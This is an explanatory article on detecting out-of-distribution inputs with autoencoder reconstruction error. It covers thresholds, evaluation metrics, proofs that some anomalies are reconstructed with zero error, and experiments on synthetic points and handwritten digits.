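# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by reconstruction error: how it works and where it fails

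## How a model trained on normal data flags unusual inputs

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that do not belong with the rest, such as a failing motor among healthy ones, an attack in ordinary network traffic, or a rare kind of star in a sky survey. One common method needs no examples of anomalies. Engineers train a model to reproduce ordinary data, then measure how much its copy of each new input differs from the original. They call this difference the reconstruction error and treat a large one as a sign that the input is unusual. The model is usually an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code.

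Normal data are the data that a detector trains on and should treat as familiar. "Normal" here does not refer to the Gaussian distribution. An out-of-distribution input is one that the process that generates the normal data would never or very rarely produce. An anomaly is an input that the detector should flag, and in most experiments the anomalies are out-of-distribution inputs.

In 1995, Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues at Siemens described in *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction* how they trained classifiers on labelled recordings of a healthy electric motor and of the same motor with one of three faults. The classifiers correctly classified 92% to 100% of new recordings from that motor, but only 25% to 55% of recordings from a second motor. Because fault recordings don't exist for a motor that has not yet broken down, they turned to a model that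 learns from the healthy motor alone.

### The procedure

In *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection*, Rasyidi, Alhussein and colleagues (2025) apply the standard method to three public network traffic datasets. They keep only the training records labelled as normal and rescale every numerical feature to mean zero and variance one, so that features with large values don't dominate the error. They train an autoencoder to reproduce these records, then compute its error on each one. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of those errors do not exceed, and flag any new record with a higher error as an anomaly.

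Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of attacks, and the false alarm rate is roughly known in advance. By construction, one in twenty normal training records has a reconstruction error above the threshold. New normal traffic will set off false alarms at about the same rate, or somewhat more often, because the model was not trained on it.

### Encoder, bottleneck and reconstruction error

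An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder $E$ turns an input $x$ of $n$ numbers into a code $z$ of $k$ numbers, and the decoder $D$ turns the code back into $n$ numbers:

$$z = E(x), \qquad \hat{x} = D(z).$$

The space of possible codes is the latent space. When $k$ is smaller than $n$, the code is a bottleneck: the model has to rebuild the input from fewer numbers than the input contains. The reconstruction error is most often the mean squared difference between the input and its copy,

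$$e(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2,$$

and training adjusts the weights of $E$ and $D$ to make the average of $e$ over all training examples as small as possible. Some authors leave out the division by $n$ or take a square root at the end. Neither changes which of two inputs gets the higher score.

Ordinary supervised training pairs each input with a label that a person has supplied. Here each input serves as its own target, as Williams, Baxter and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of RNN for Outlier Detection in Data Mining*, explained in 2002 for what they called replicator neural networks. There is an error to minimise although nobody has labelled anything, hence the name self-supervised. (Many papers say "unsupervised" for the same thing. Someone may still have had to decide which records were normal enough to train on.)

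The bottleneck is there to stop the model from copying its input. Without some restriction, an autoencoder may learn the identity function, which returns every input unchanged and so gives every input an error of zero (Michelucci, 2022, *An Introduction to Autoencoders*). Michelucci trained autoencoders with codes of different widths on images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. A code of 16 numbers was enough for legible copies, and 64 gave much better ones. With only 8, a 4 came back as a 9 and a 2 as something like a 3.

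Sakurada and Yairi (2014), in *Dimensionality Reduction with the Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection of Spacecrafts*, tested detection without the restriction. They used 17 readings, such as temperatures, voltages and currents, from a Japanese satellite over 965 time steps. They trained on the first 600, and engineers knew that a fault had occurred near step 960. Principal component analysis, a linear method that keeps only the directions along which the data vary most, gave a clear jump in error towards the end of the record when it kept 6 directions. When it kept all 17, the errors shrank to around $10^{-14}$ everywhere and no longer revealed the fault. Their autoencoder still revealed it with 17 hidden units. They attribute this to an autoencoder's ability to form an over-complete basis, a set of more features than the data strictly need, and still reduce the data to their main patterns.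 They say a penalty on large weights keeps the model from overfitting the training data, whereas Michelucci lists such penalties, along with the narrow code, as a way to keep an autoencoder from learning the identity function.

### A worked example

Suppose that the normal data are pairs of readings from two thermometers on the same pipe, and that the two always agree. Every normal point then lies on the line $(t, t)$. One number is enough to describe such a point, so a code of width one loses nothing. The model can take the average of the two readings as the code and write that average out twice:

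$$z = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}, \qquad \hat{x} = (z, z).$$

The normal point (5, 5) has the code 5 and comes back as (5, 5), with error 0. The point (3, 1) has the code 2 and comes back as (2, 2), the nearest point on the line. Its coordinates are off by 1 and −1, so the mean squared error is 1. A point with a little measurement noise, (2.1, 1.9), also comes back as (2, 2), but its error is 0.01. Any threshold between 0.01 and 1 accepts the noisy point and flags (3, 1).

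Readings of 3 and 1 may each be normal for this pipe, but the combination is odd, and a separate limit on each thermometer would miss it. Catching such combinations is the method's main attraction when there are dozens or thousands of variables. The error here is $((x_1 - x_2)/2)^2$, which depends only on how far the readings disagree, so the method misses an abnormally hot pipe when the two readings agree. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) develops this weakness into proofs that the method can fail.

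### Why common patterns come out better

A model with a bottleneck cannot reproduce everything, and the average error determines which patterns it reproduces well. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 training points lie on the line and 10 lie elsewhere, and that a change in the weights would bring the model closer to the 10 but add 0.1 to the error on each of the 990. This would add 99 to the total error, so the average would fall only if the error on each of the 10 fell by more than 9.9. If the reduction is smaller than that, training leaves the rare points badly reproduced. Squaring the errors weakens this effect somewhat, because a few points very far from the rest have errors so large that reducing them can lower the average.

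Williams and colleagues give the same reason in words, saying that minimising the mean squared error makes the model more likely to reconstruct common patterns well and less likely to do so for outliers. But this argument applies only to common and rare patterns within the training data. An input unlike anything in that data doesn't contribute to the average, so training does nothing either to lower its error or to keep it high. The method therefore depends on the further assumption that the model will reproduce unfamiliar inputs worse than familiar ones.

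The use of autoencoders in anomaly detection dates back to at least 1992, 22 years before the Sakurada and Yairi paper that recent work often cites for it. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) applied the idea to a neural network that steered a test vehicle from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. Pomerleau added a second set of outputs that had to reproduce the image. He expected the few hidden units to encode features common in training, such as road edges and lane markers, and to encode a strange road badly. The score was one minus the correlation between the image and its copy. Correlation ignores overall changes in brightness and contrast, which can differ even on a familiar road. The vehicle drove faster when the score was low. Over a quarter of a mile in which a one-lane road became a two-lane street, the score had a correlation of 0.92 with the network's steering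 error. This is good evidence that the network reconstructs unfamiliar roads badly, but it covers only one road and one kind of novelty.

In *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995) built a classifier on the same expectation, that a network trained on one class would reproduce that class accurately but not the other.

### Clean and contaminated training data

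The cases this assumption must cover depend on whether the training data contain anomalies. In one setting, all the training data are normal. Petsche and colleagues, for example, could record a motor while they knew it was healthy, so any later fault was new to the model. In the other setting, the data include a few anomalies, and the same data are used for both training and detection. Bouman and Heskes call the first setting semi-supervised and the second unsupervised, but Rasyidi and colleagues train only on normal traffic and call that unsupervised.

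A model trained on a mix of normal and anomalous data may learn the anomalies too. Rasyidi and colleagues warn that if the training traffic contains enough unlabelled attacks, an autoencoder can learn to reproduce them as part of the normal pattern. How many is enough depends on the data. Williams and colleagues ran their network on an artificial data set of 75 records, 14 of them outliers, and all 14 had errors among the 16 highest. On a set of 20 wood measurements with 4 outliers, the outliers ranked 3rd, 7th, 9th and 19th by error, so the ranking was little use for finding them. Outliers made up about a fifth of the records in both sets, but they stood well apart from the rest in the artificial data and were hard to find by eye in the wood data.

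In a much larger example from astronomy, Quispe-Huaynasi, Roig and colleagues (2026), in *J-PLUS*, described about 2.7 million stars by their brightness through 12 filters. They trained an autoencoder to compress each star's measurements to five numbers and reconstruct them, using a large part of the collection, including any rare stars that had passed the quality checks. They then scored the whole collection and flagged about 63,000 objects. Low-mass stars were one of the largest flagged groups. They make up roughly 70% of the stars in the Galaxy, but few were in the training sample, so the model reproduced them badly. A high error therefore shows, at best, that an input was rare in the training data, and it may be common elsewhere.

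### Where to put the threshold

A lower threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms, so the choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Quispe-Huaynasi and colleagues wanted candidates for follow-up telescope observations and could tolerate many false leads. They flagged every object whose error was more than one standard deviation above the mean, with both calculated from stars held back for validation. This threshold was at about the 98th percentile of errors. In a bell-shaped distribution it would have been at the 84th, but reconstruction errors tend to have a long upper tail, so the same number of standard deviations can give quite different false-alarm rates on different data.

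They also checked how many candidates a stricter rule would have removed. Of 102 candidate carbon stars, 34 would have remained at two standard deviations and 11 at three. Of 303 candidate pairs of a white dwarf with an ordinary star, all 303 would have remained at two and 300 at three, so no single threshold suited both groups.

False alarms about a factory motor are expensive, so Petsche and colleagues set the threshold at five standard deviations above the training mean, and their system reported a motor as bad only if more than five of the last ten measurements exceeded it. When they wrote the paper, they had installed three systems and had seen one real failure, a clogged filter on the inlet of a water pump. The average daily score rose from less than one standard deviation above the training mean to more than twenty, so almost any threshold would have caught the failure.

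### Variational autoencoders and forecasts

In a variational autoencoder (VAE) the encoder does not give a single code. For each number in the code it gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model draws the code at random from the Gaussian distribution they describe. The training loss has a second term:

$$L(x) = e(x) + \beta \cdot D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z \mid x)$ is the distribution that the encoder gives for the input $x$, and $p(z)$ is a fixed reference, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far $q(z \mid x)$ departs from $p(z)$. With this reference, if the code is a single number and $q(z \mid x)$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence equals $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. This is 0 when the two distributions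 match and 2 when $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$. The divergence term is meant to keep the codes of normal data together in one region. A larger weight $\beta$ pulls the codes more strongly towards the reference but makes the reconstructions somewhat less accurate. The reconstruction error can still serve as the anomaly score.

For sequential data, a model can forecast each value instead of reconstructing it. It predicts the next value from the previous $w$ values, $\hat{x}_t = f(x_{t-w}, \dots, x_{t-1})$, and the score is the squared prediction error, $(x_t - \hat{x}_t)^2$. For example, after temperatures of 20, 21 and 22, a model trained on steady warming will forecast 23, so a reading of 23.1 scores 0.01 and a reading of 29 scores 36. This method is also self-supervised, since the target is the next value in the record. The function $f$ is often an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent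 network that carries information along the sequence. A forecaster cannot copy the value under test, because that value is not among its inputs. But it gives a high score to anything unpredictable, such as an operator switching on a heater, even if that happens every day.

### Measuring how well a detector works

Evaluation does need labelled anomalies. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 normal inputs and 10 anomalies, and a detector with its threshold at the 95th percentile flags 50 of the normal inputs and 8 of the anomalies. Recall, the share of anomalies that the detector flags, is 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies, is 8 out of 58, or about 0.14. If the test set instead contained 1,000 anomalies and the same detector flagged the same share of them, recall would still be 0.8, but precision would rise to 800 out of 850, or about 0.94. Precision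 measured on a test set where anomalies are common is therefore a poor guide to precision where they are rare.

Both measures depend on the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. For example, if two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means that every anomaly scores above every normal input, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score normal inputs higher than anomalies. Because the AUROC doesn't account for the threshold or the rarity of anomalies, a detector with a high AUROC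 can still have a precision as low as 0.14.

Rasyidi and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.90, 0.96 and 0.94 for the best ordinary autoencoders on their three collections of network traffic. Among versions with a simulated quantum circuit as one layer, those trained with the variational term averaged 0.855, slightly below the 0.877 for those trained with the plain loss. A classifier trained on labelled attacks beat the autoencoder on two of the three collections when it had examples of every attack type.

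In the comparison more relevant to unfamiliar inputs, both models were tested on an attack type left out of the classifier's training data. On the NSL-KDD dataset, the classifier averaged 0.76 and the autoencoder 0.94. On UNSW-NB15, the classifier still did better, averaging 0.93 against 0.83. The autoencoder's results on UNSW-NB15 varied widely between attack types, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so its errors separated some kinds of attack from normal traffic much less well than the average indicates.

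## What can be proved about reconstruction error

The training loss is computed only on normal data, so a model can reach the lowest possible loss and still reconstruct an anomaly perfectly, as the identity function does.

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, formalise this gap for medical images. They treat an abnormal image as a healthy image $x$ plus a lesion $\delta$. Ideally, the model would receive $x + \delta$ and return $x$, so that subtracting the output from the input would leave only the lesion. But the model is trained only to reproduce healthy images, so training doesn't determine what it does with $\delta$. Bauer, Nakajima and Müller (2022) similarly point out that two common safeguards, a narrow code and a penalty that keeps most hidden units inactive, don't explicitly penalise the reconstruction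 of anomalies.

The error on an unfamiliar input therefore depends on how the model extrapolates beyond its training data. For linear models, a short calculation gives this error exactly.

### Zero error far from all the data

If the training readings in the earlier two-thermometer example run from 0 to 10 degrees, the nearest training point to (100, 100) is (10, 10), about 127 units away. Yet averaging turns (100, 100) into the code 100, which is decoded as (100, 100) with error 0. The slightly noisy but ordinary reading (2.1, 1.9) has an error of 0.01, so the detector ranks it as more unusual than (100, 100). Low error on an input unlike the training data is called outlier reconstruction, or out-of-bounds reconstruction when the input lies far outside the training data.

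Bouman and Heskes, building on a 1988 paper by Bourlard and Kamp, prove that principal component analysis always has such points. Suppose it keeps $k$ directions, and write them as the columns of a matrix $V$. The columns have length one and stand at right angles to each other, so $V^\top V = I$. The code of an input $x$ is $V^\top x$ and its copy is $VV^\top x$. Now choose any $k$ numbers $c$ and construct the input $a = Vc$. Its copy is

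$$VV^\top a = V(V^\top V)c = Vc = a,$$

so its error is zero. Nothing limits the size of $c$. To get away from all the training points at once, start from a code at the outer edge of the training codes and move outwards. The distance to every training point then grows without limit while the error stays at zero. For the thermometers, $V$ is the single column $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and $c = 100\sqrt{2}$ gives (100, 100).

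The same proof covers linear autoencoders, whose encoder and decoder only multiply by matrices. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that a linear autoencoder with the lowest possible squared error keeps the same $k$-dimensional space as principal component analysis. It may use different coordinates for the code, say $CV^\top x$ for some invertible matrix $C$, but the decoder is then $VC^{-1}$ and the two together still give $VV^\top x$. Adding linear layers makes no difference, because a product of matrices is another matrix. Bias terms don't help either. Bouman and Heskes show that the best biases subtract the training mean before encoding and add it back afterwards, which moves the zero-error line to pass through the mean.

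Ghafourian, Shui and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted collapse regularized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, give an example in which the normal data form a Gaussian cloud with variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Their linear autoencoder has a one-number code, which keeps only the first coordinate, so the error depends only on the second. The point (20, 0) is ten standard deviations from the centre and has error 0, while (0, 1) is one standard deviation away and has error 0.5. Such a detector works only if anomalies differ from normal data in the direction where normal data vary least. Ghafourian and colleagues therefore add the size of the code to both the training loss and the anomaly score.

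### Why ReLU networks can fail in the same way

Most autoencoders in use are not linear. Between layers they usually apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a number $u$ with $\max(0, u)$. A unit is off when $u$ is negative and on when $u$ is positive. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant.

Bouman and Heskes extend their proof to a very small network of this kind, with one ReLU unit as its code and normal data on the line $(t, t)$. To reproduce the data, the unit has to be on for every training point, and it stays on for larger values too. With the code $\max(0, (x_1 + x_2)/2)$, the thermometer model still returns (100, 100) exactly, so it misses an overheated pipe. At (−5, −5) the unit is off, the copy is (0, 0) and the error is 25, so the model can detect a frozen pipe.

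The argument for larger networks is not a proof. Only a few units are on at the edge of the data, and if no unit switches on or off beyond it, the network is linear from there outwards. A network has finitely many units, so along any straight line away from the data the switching must eventually stop. After that point, as the input moves along the line at a constant rate, the reconstruction also moves in a straight line at a constant rate. The error stays low only if the reconstruction moves in the same direction as the input and at nearly the same rate.

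The detector can fail even if that match is only approximate. If the copy rises by 0.99 degrees for every degree by which both thermometers rise, the error is 0.01 at (10, 10), 1 at (100, 100) and 100 at (1000, 1000). A detector with a threshold of 0.1 would flag the hotter pairs, but it would accept every pair of equal readings up to about 31 degrees, three times the highest reading in its training data.

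The sigmoid activation function levels off at both ends, so a network whose hidden units are all sigmoids can produce only a bounded range of reconstructions, and any input far enough from that range must have a large error. Inputs closer in can still have low errors, and Bouman and Heskes found such errors between two clusters of normal points. Pixel values have a fixed range, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the rest, and any false negative must lie within that range.

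### How the majority sets what the model learns

The linear theory also gives the exact point at which a small group in the training data begins to matter. Suppose that 99% of the training points have the form $(x, 0)$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 1% have the form $(0, y)$, where $y$ has mean 0 and variance $v$. The model keeps one direction, at an angle $\theta$ to the first axis. It reproduces the part of each point that lies along this direction and loses the rest. The squared length it loses is $x^2\sin^2\theta$ for a majority point and $y^2\cos^2\theta$ for a minority point, so the average loss over the training data is

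$$0.99\,\sin^2\theta + 0.01\,v\,\cos^2\theta.$$

As $\theta$ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, this changes monotonically from $0.01v$ to $0.99$, so its minimum is at one end. The model keeps the majority's axis if $v < 99$ and switches to the minority's axis once $v$ exceeds 99. In standard deviations, the minority has to spread almost ten times as widely as the majority before it affects the direction. If the minority's share is $p$, the switch comes at $v = (1-p)/p$, which is 9 for a share of 10% and 1 for an even split.

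Below the switch, the copy of every minority point is (0, 0). The point (0, 3) has an error of 4.5, while majority points have an error of zero, so the AUROC is 1. An engineer would want this result if the minority points are faults that slipped into the training data. If they are a rare but legitimate state, such as a machine starting up, the detector raises a false alarm nearly every time. Above the switch, the minority points are reproduced exactly and the majority points are not, so the AUROC falls to 0. A code of two numbers would reproduce both groups exactly, so the detector would perform at chance.

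The calculation shows that the result depends on a group's share of the records multiplied by its variance, so knowing that only 1% of the records are contaminated isn't enough to predict whether the detector will work. Real data rarely lie exactly on two axes, and an actual training set would make the jump at 99 less sharp.

### When normal data come in several kinds

Normal data often consist of several groups, such as a machine's operating modes. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) describe two opposite ways reconstruction can then go wrong. They model each group as a flat space through the origin, such as a line or a plane. The union of the groups contains every point that belongs to at least one of them, the join is the smallest flat space that contains them all, and the meet is the part they share.

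In a plant whose two pumps never run together, normal flow readings are $(x, 0)$ or $(0, y)$, so the union is a pair of axes and the join is the whole plane. A reading of (5, 5), with both pumps running, is abnormal. But linear maps preserve sums, so a linear model that reproduces (5, 0) and (0, 5) also reproduces (5, 5) with zero error. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness. If every anomaly lies in the join, normal inputs and anomalies all score zero and the AUROC is 0.5. With a third sensor that normally reads zero, a fault at (5, 0, 3) would still be detectable, because that point lies outside the join.

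The best set of outputs for a detector would be exactly the union of the two axes. Adding other points to this set can only reduce its distance from anomalies, which the detector relies on. A linear model cannot have exactly this set of outputs, because the sum of any two of its outputs is also a possible output, and (5, 0) + (0, 5) = (5, 5) is not on either axis.

A nonlinear model can do it with a code of one number. Since flows are never negative, the encoder can take the difference between the two readings and the decoder can send positive differences to the first pump and negative ones to the second:

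$$z = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \hat{x} = \big(\max(0, z),\ \max(0, -z)\big).$$

This model returns (5, 0) and (0, 5) unchanged and turns (5, 5) into (0, 0), with an error of 25. Nonlinearity makes this solution possible but does not ensure that training finds it. If the code has two numbers, a network that copies both readings and one that computes their difference both have zero training loss, so the loss does not favor the second, which is the useful one. The model above also returns (100, 0) unchanged, however large the readings in the training data were, so excluding the join does not prevent out-of-bounds reconstruction. Yamaç and colleagues conclude that the model also needs a training signal that separates normal inputs from others. They supply one by altering normal inputs and pushing the model's copies away from the altered versions.

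In a test of the geometry on artificial data from two groups whose join is a plane, a linear autoencoder with a two-number code had almost the same average error on new normal points (0.143) as on anomalies inside the plane (0.136), and an AUROC of 0.456. A ReLU autoencoder with the same code width averaged 0.244 on new normal points and 1.624 on the anomalies, with an AUROC of 1.000. This confirms that a nonlinear model can come close to the union of the two groups in a small example chosen for the purpose.

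A code that is too narrow causes the opposite problem. Suppose a machine has two equally common modes. Its load varies in both, a second quantity varies only in the first mode, and a third only in the second. Normal points are then $(x, y, 0)$ or $(x, 0, z)$. Let each quantity have mean 0 and variance 1 in the modes where it varies. Over all the data, the load has variance 1 and the other two have variance 0.5, because each of those is zero half the time. A linear model with a code of one number therefore keeps only the load. It returns the normal point (2, 3, 0) as (2, 0, 0), with an error of 3. The point (2, 1, 1) belongs to neither mode, but its error is only 0.67.

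Yamaç and colleagues call the tendency to keep what the groups share meet preference. They prove it for linear autoencoders when $M$ groups are equally common and the directions specific to each group stand at right angles to one another. The model keeps the shared directions first whenever

$$\sigma^2_{\text{shared}} > \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{specific}}}{M}.$$

The model ranks each direction by its variance multiplied by the share of the data that uses it. With ten modes, a direction specific to one of them therefore needs more than ten times the variance of a shared direction before the model keeps it first. The 1% minority was hidden for the same reason.

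Widening the code doesn't fix the linear model of this machine. With two numbers, the code keeps the load and one other direction, so the model still misrepresents at least one of the two modes. With three, the model reproduces every input exactly, so the detector can't identify any faults. Tuning the code width of a linear model on such data therefore means choosing between false alarms and missed faults.

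### Does the network simply copy its input?

Another explanation of outlier reconstruction is that the network learns to return whatever it receives. You, Cui and colleagues (2022) call this the "identical shortcut" in *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*. They trained a single model on photographs of industrial products in 15 categories. The model reconstructed features that a pretrained image network had extracted from the photographs. With each of three common architectures, the AUROC rose to a peak and then fell sharply while the training loss kept shrinking. The fall was much smaller for a transformer, a network that combines features from different parts of an image by weighted averaging.

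You et al. explain the fall in detection performance with what they call a rough analysis of a single layer that computes $y = xW + b$. Training pushes $y$ towards $x$, and an easy solution is to make $W$ the identity matrix and $b$ zero. The layer then copies anomalies as faithfully as normal inputs. When they trained a separate network of the simplest type for each category, detection kept improving as the loss fell. They infer that networks are more likely to learn to copy when the normal data are more varied, because learning 15 kinds of object is harder than learning to copy.

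Cai and colleagues call this explanation erroneous because it leaves out the bottleneck. The matrix $W$ in the single layer is square, so the layer need not lose information, but an autoencoder compresses its input into a narrower code. Suppose the layer before the code has $m$ numbers and the code has $k$. Matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ lead into and out of the code, and copying every vector requires $W_1W_2 = I$. Cai and colleagues count $m^2$ equations and $2mk$ unknown weights, and conclude that no solution exists when $k$ is less than $m/2$.

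Two of the three conference reviewers asked what theorem justified this count, and one of them called it an argument, not a mathematical proof. Cai and colleagues replied by citing the rule for when systems of linear equations have a solution. The reviewers' objection is sound, because the unknown weights multiply each other, so the equations are not linear. But Cai and colleagues' conclusion is right, and a simpler argument gives a stronger version of it. After passing through $k$ numbers, the outputs of two linear layers can fill at most $k$ dimensions, so they cannot reproduce every vector of $m$ numbers unless $k$ is at least $m$. The true limit is therefore $m$, not $m/2$. With $m = 2$ and $k = 1$, for example, the count allows a solution because there are four equations and four unknowns, but no linear code of one number can reproduce every point in the plane.

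An autoencoder with a bottleneck cannot reconstruct every input exactly, even with nonlinear layers. A continuous function that maps $n$ numbers to fewer than $n$ must give some pairs of different inputs the same code. The decoder then returns the same output for both inputs in a pair, so at least one reconstruction is wrong.

Cai and colleagues also looked for copying in practice, in an autoencoder trained on healthy chest X-rays with $m = 1024$. Widening the code reduced the errors up to about 512 numbers and made no difference beyond that. Even with wider codes, errors were lowest on the training images, higher on new healthy images and highest on abnormal ones. A network that copied its input would have had the same error on all three. This is reasonable evidence that the network did not copy its input, although its bottleneck was wide enough to allow something close to copying.

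An autoencoder that cannot copy its input can still be a poor detector. With a code of 128 numbers, far too narrow for copying, the AUROC on these X-rays was only 0.605. It rose to 0.729 with 4 numbers and fell to 0.665 with one. On brain scans with and without tumours, it was 0.865 with 128 numbers, peaked at 0.871 with 32 and fell to 0.366 with one, so with the narrowest code healthy scans tended to score as more unusual than scans with tumours. Cai and colleagues explain these peaks by arguing that the code should carry as much information as normal images contain and no more, and that brain scans need a wider code because they vary more. They acknowledge that their autoencoders still reproduce some abnormal regions even when the code is too narrow for copying, and attribute this to the network's ability to generalise.

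The thermometer model shows the same thing without an experiment. Its code is too narrow to copy every input, yet the model reproduces (100, 100) perfectly. A narrow code limits the dimension of the set of well-reproduced inputs, but not how far that set extends or whether it contains anomalies.

The decline that You and colleagues observed is still real, and join blindness is one possible explanation. A model that has to reproduce 15 kinds of product may also come to reproduce mixtures of their features, which would lower the errors on defects without any general copying. Testing on random noise would help to distinguish this explanation from general copying. A copying network would reproduce the noise well, while a network that had learned only mixtures of product features should not.

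Researchers still use the copying explanation. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) cites You and colleagues as having shown that common architectures are inherently prone to copying. *BoRAD* (2026) defines the copying shortcut more loosely, as a representation that preserves the identity of the input instead of only the structure of normal data. Under that definition, a network can have the problem without copying everything. The remedy is close to what Cai and colleagues propose, which is a code with no room for information that normal data don't contain. Much of the disagreement is over whether "copying" means reproducing every input or reproducing too many.

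### How often anomalies have low error

The zero-error proofs show that some out-of-distribution inputs are reconstructed perfectly, but how often a detector meets such inputs depends on what causes the anomalies. In the thermometer example, a detector with a threshold of 0.01 accepts any pair of readings that differ by at most 0.2 degrees. If a fault makes each thermometer show an unrelated random value between 0 and 100, the detector misses only about 0.4% of the faults. If the fault is an overheated pipe and both thermometers work, the same detector misses it every time.

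Accidental matches are even rarer when there are many variables. In Michelucci's experiment, the digit images have 784 pixels and one of the codes has 16 numbers. If a linear model keeps 16 directions out of 784, its copy of random noise centred on zero retains, on average, 16/784, or about 2%, of the noise's squared length. The other 98% becomes error. But real anomalies are seldom random noise. A chest X-ray with a lesion is still mostly an ordinary chest X-ray, and the lesion is made up of edges and shades that also occur in healthy tissue.

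How closely a trained network follows the geometry is also uncertain. For a linear autoencoder at its optimum, the copy is the nearest point in the set of possible outputs, and the error is the distance to that set. Yamaç and colleagues assume the same of nonlinear networks when they turn distances into errors, and they acknowledge that real autoencoders need not satisfy this. The error can be larger than the distance but never smaller. In the pump example, the nearest normal points to (5, 5) are (5, 0) and (0, 5), and either would give an error of 12.5, but the model returned (0, 0), with an error of 25. A network may therefore detect an anomaly that its decoder could produce, because its encoder assigns the anomaly a different code. Join blindness is thus certain for a linear model that reproduces all the groups, but for a nonlinear model the prediction depends on the assumption that the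 copy is the nearest point.

One recent proof supports the method. In *Two-Layer Convolutional Autoencoders Trained on Normal Data Provably Detect Unseen Anomalies*, Chen and Liu (2026) follow the weights of a small image autoencoder through training and prove that its filters, the small patterns it uses to build the copy, line up with features of the normal data. The filters fit normal features better than unfamiliar ones, which explains why anomalies have larger errors. This result is compatible with the zero-error proofs, because (100, 100) contains no unfamiliar feature. It is the familiar pattern of two equal readings at an unfamiliar size, so the result gives no reason to expect a high error there.

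Chen and Liu study the course of training, whereas the linear proofs assume that training has reached the best possible solution, which large networks may not reach. In experiments with digits, Bouman and Heskes found that regions of low error outside the normal data could depend on the random starting weights. These regions sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next.

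## Experiments with synthetic points and handwritten digits

When inputs have only two variables, an experimenter can calculate the reconstruction error everywhere in the plane and see where it is low. Bouman and Heskes did this for small networks trained on artificial points. They then looked for similar low-error regions in a network trained on handwritten digits.

### Points in the plane

They used three kinds of training data: 100 points from one Gaussian cloud, 100 from each of two clouds, and 100 scattered around the parabola $x_2 = x_1^2$. Most of the networks had five hidden units on each side of a one-number code. For the parabola, they also trained a deeper network with layers of 100 and 20 units on each side. They mapped each network's errors and coloured every area where the error was below 0.1.

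The ReLU network trained on one cloud had a low-error area well outside the cloud, where the error was lower than in much of the cloud itself. Further down and to the left, the copies were no longer exact, but the errors stayed low enough to mislead a detector. Both networks trained on the parabola had even larger low-error areas beyond the data, so the extra layers did not remove the fault. With two clouds, a low-error area appeared between them. Bouman and Heskes suspect that the units responsible had hardly moved from their random starting values.

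The sigmoid networks did better. With one cloud, the low-error area stopped at the outermost points, but with two clouds, a band of fairly low error ran across the gap between them. Much of this band had lower errors than many normal points, though no point in it had a lower error than every normal point.

When the code is a single number, the decoder's output traces a continuous curve as the code changes. A curve that passes through both clouds has to cross the gap between them, so inputs on that part of the curve can have low reconstruction errors.

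Bouman and Heskes consider smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid safer for anomaly detection, but deep sigmoid networks are hard to train because the training signal shrinks from layer to layer. Image autoencoders therefore mostly use ReLU units, with a sigmoid only at the output.

These maps cover all the inputs near the data, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of test anomalies. But each map shows a single trained network, so they establish that such areas occur, not how often.

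### Searching the codes of a digit network

Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a code of only two numbers and mapped the reconstruction error over its latent space, because mapping it over all possible 784-pixel images is infeasible. They decoded each point on a grid over the latent space into an image, passed that image through the whole network and measured the error. Then they marked the codes of the training images on the same map. A low-error spot with few training codes nearby is suspicious, and decoding it shows what kind of image the network reproduces well there.

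They trained one network on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s from the MNIST dataset. At about (−4.2, −5.2), well away from the training codes, they found an image that shared some features with these digits but didn't look like any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the best-reproduced training image had an error of 8.47. A second network, trained on 0s and 1s, had a very small low-error area on the border between the two classes. The image there mixed features of both digits and had an error of 0.022, against 1.61 for the best-reproduced training image. Any threshold set from the training errors would accept both images.

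These figures are presumably sums of squared errors over all 784 pixels, since pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and a mean squared error could not exceed 1. An error of 8.47 then corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.10 per pixel, and an error of 0.014 to a difference of about 0.004.

Part of this gap comes from how the search works. Two numbers cannot describe all the irregularities of real handwriting, so every training image loses some detail when it is reconstructed. A decoded image contains only what the decoder can produce, so it loses much less. The fairest comparison would be with ordinary-looking 4s, 5s and 7s decoded from the middle of the training codes. Still, a detector has to rank every input it receives, and this one ranks a non-digit as more familiar than every digit it was trained on.

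Some low-error areas away from the bulk of the data are harmless. At the edge of the 1s, the same search found a 1 drawn on a steep diagonal. The training data contained few like it, but most people would want the detector to accept it.

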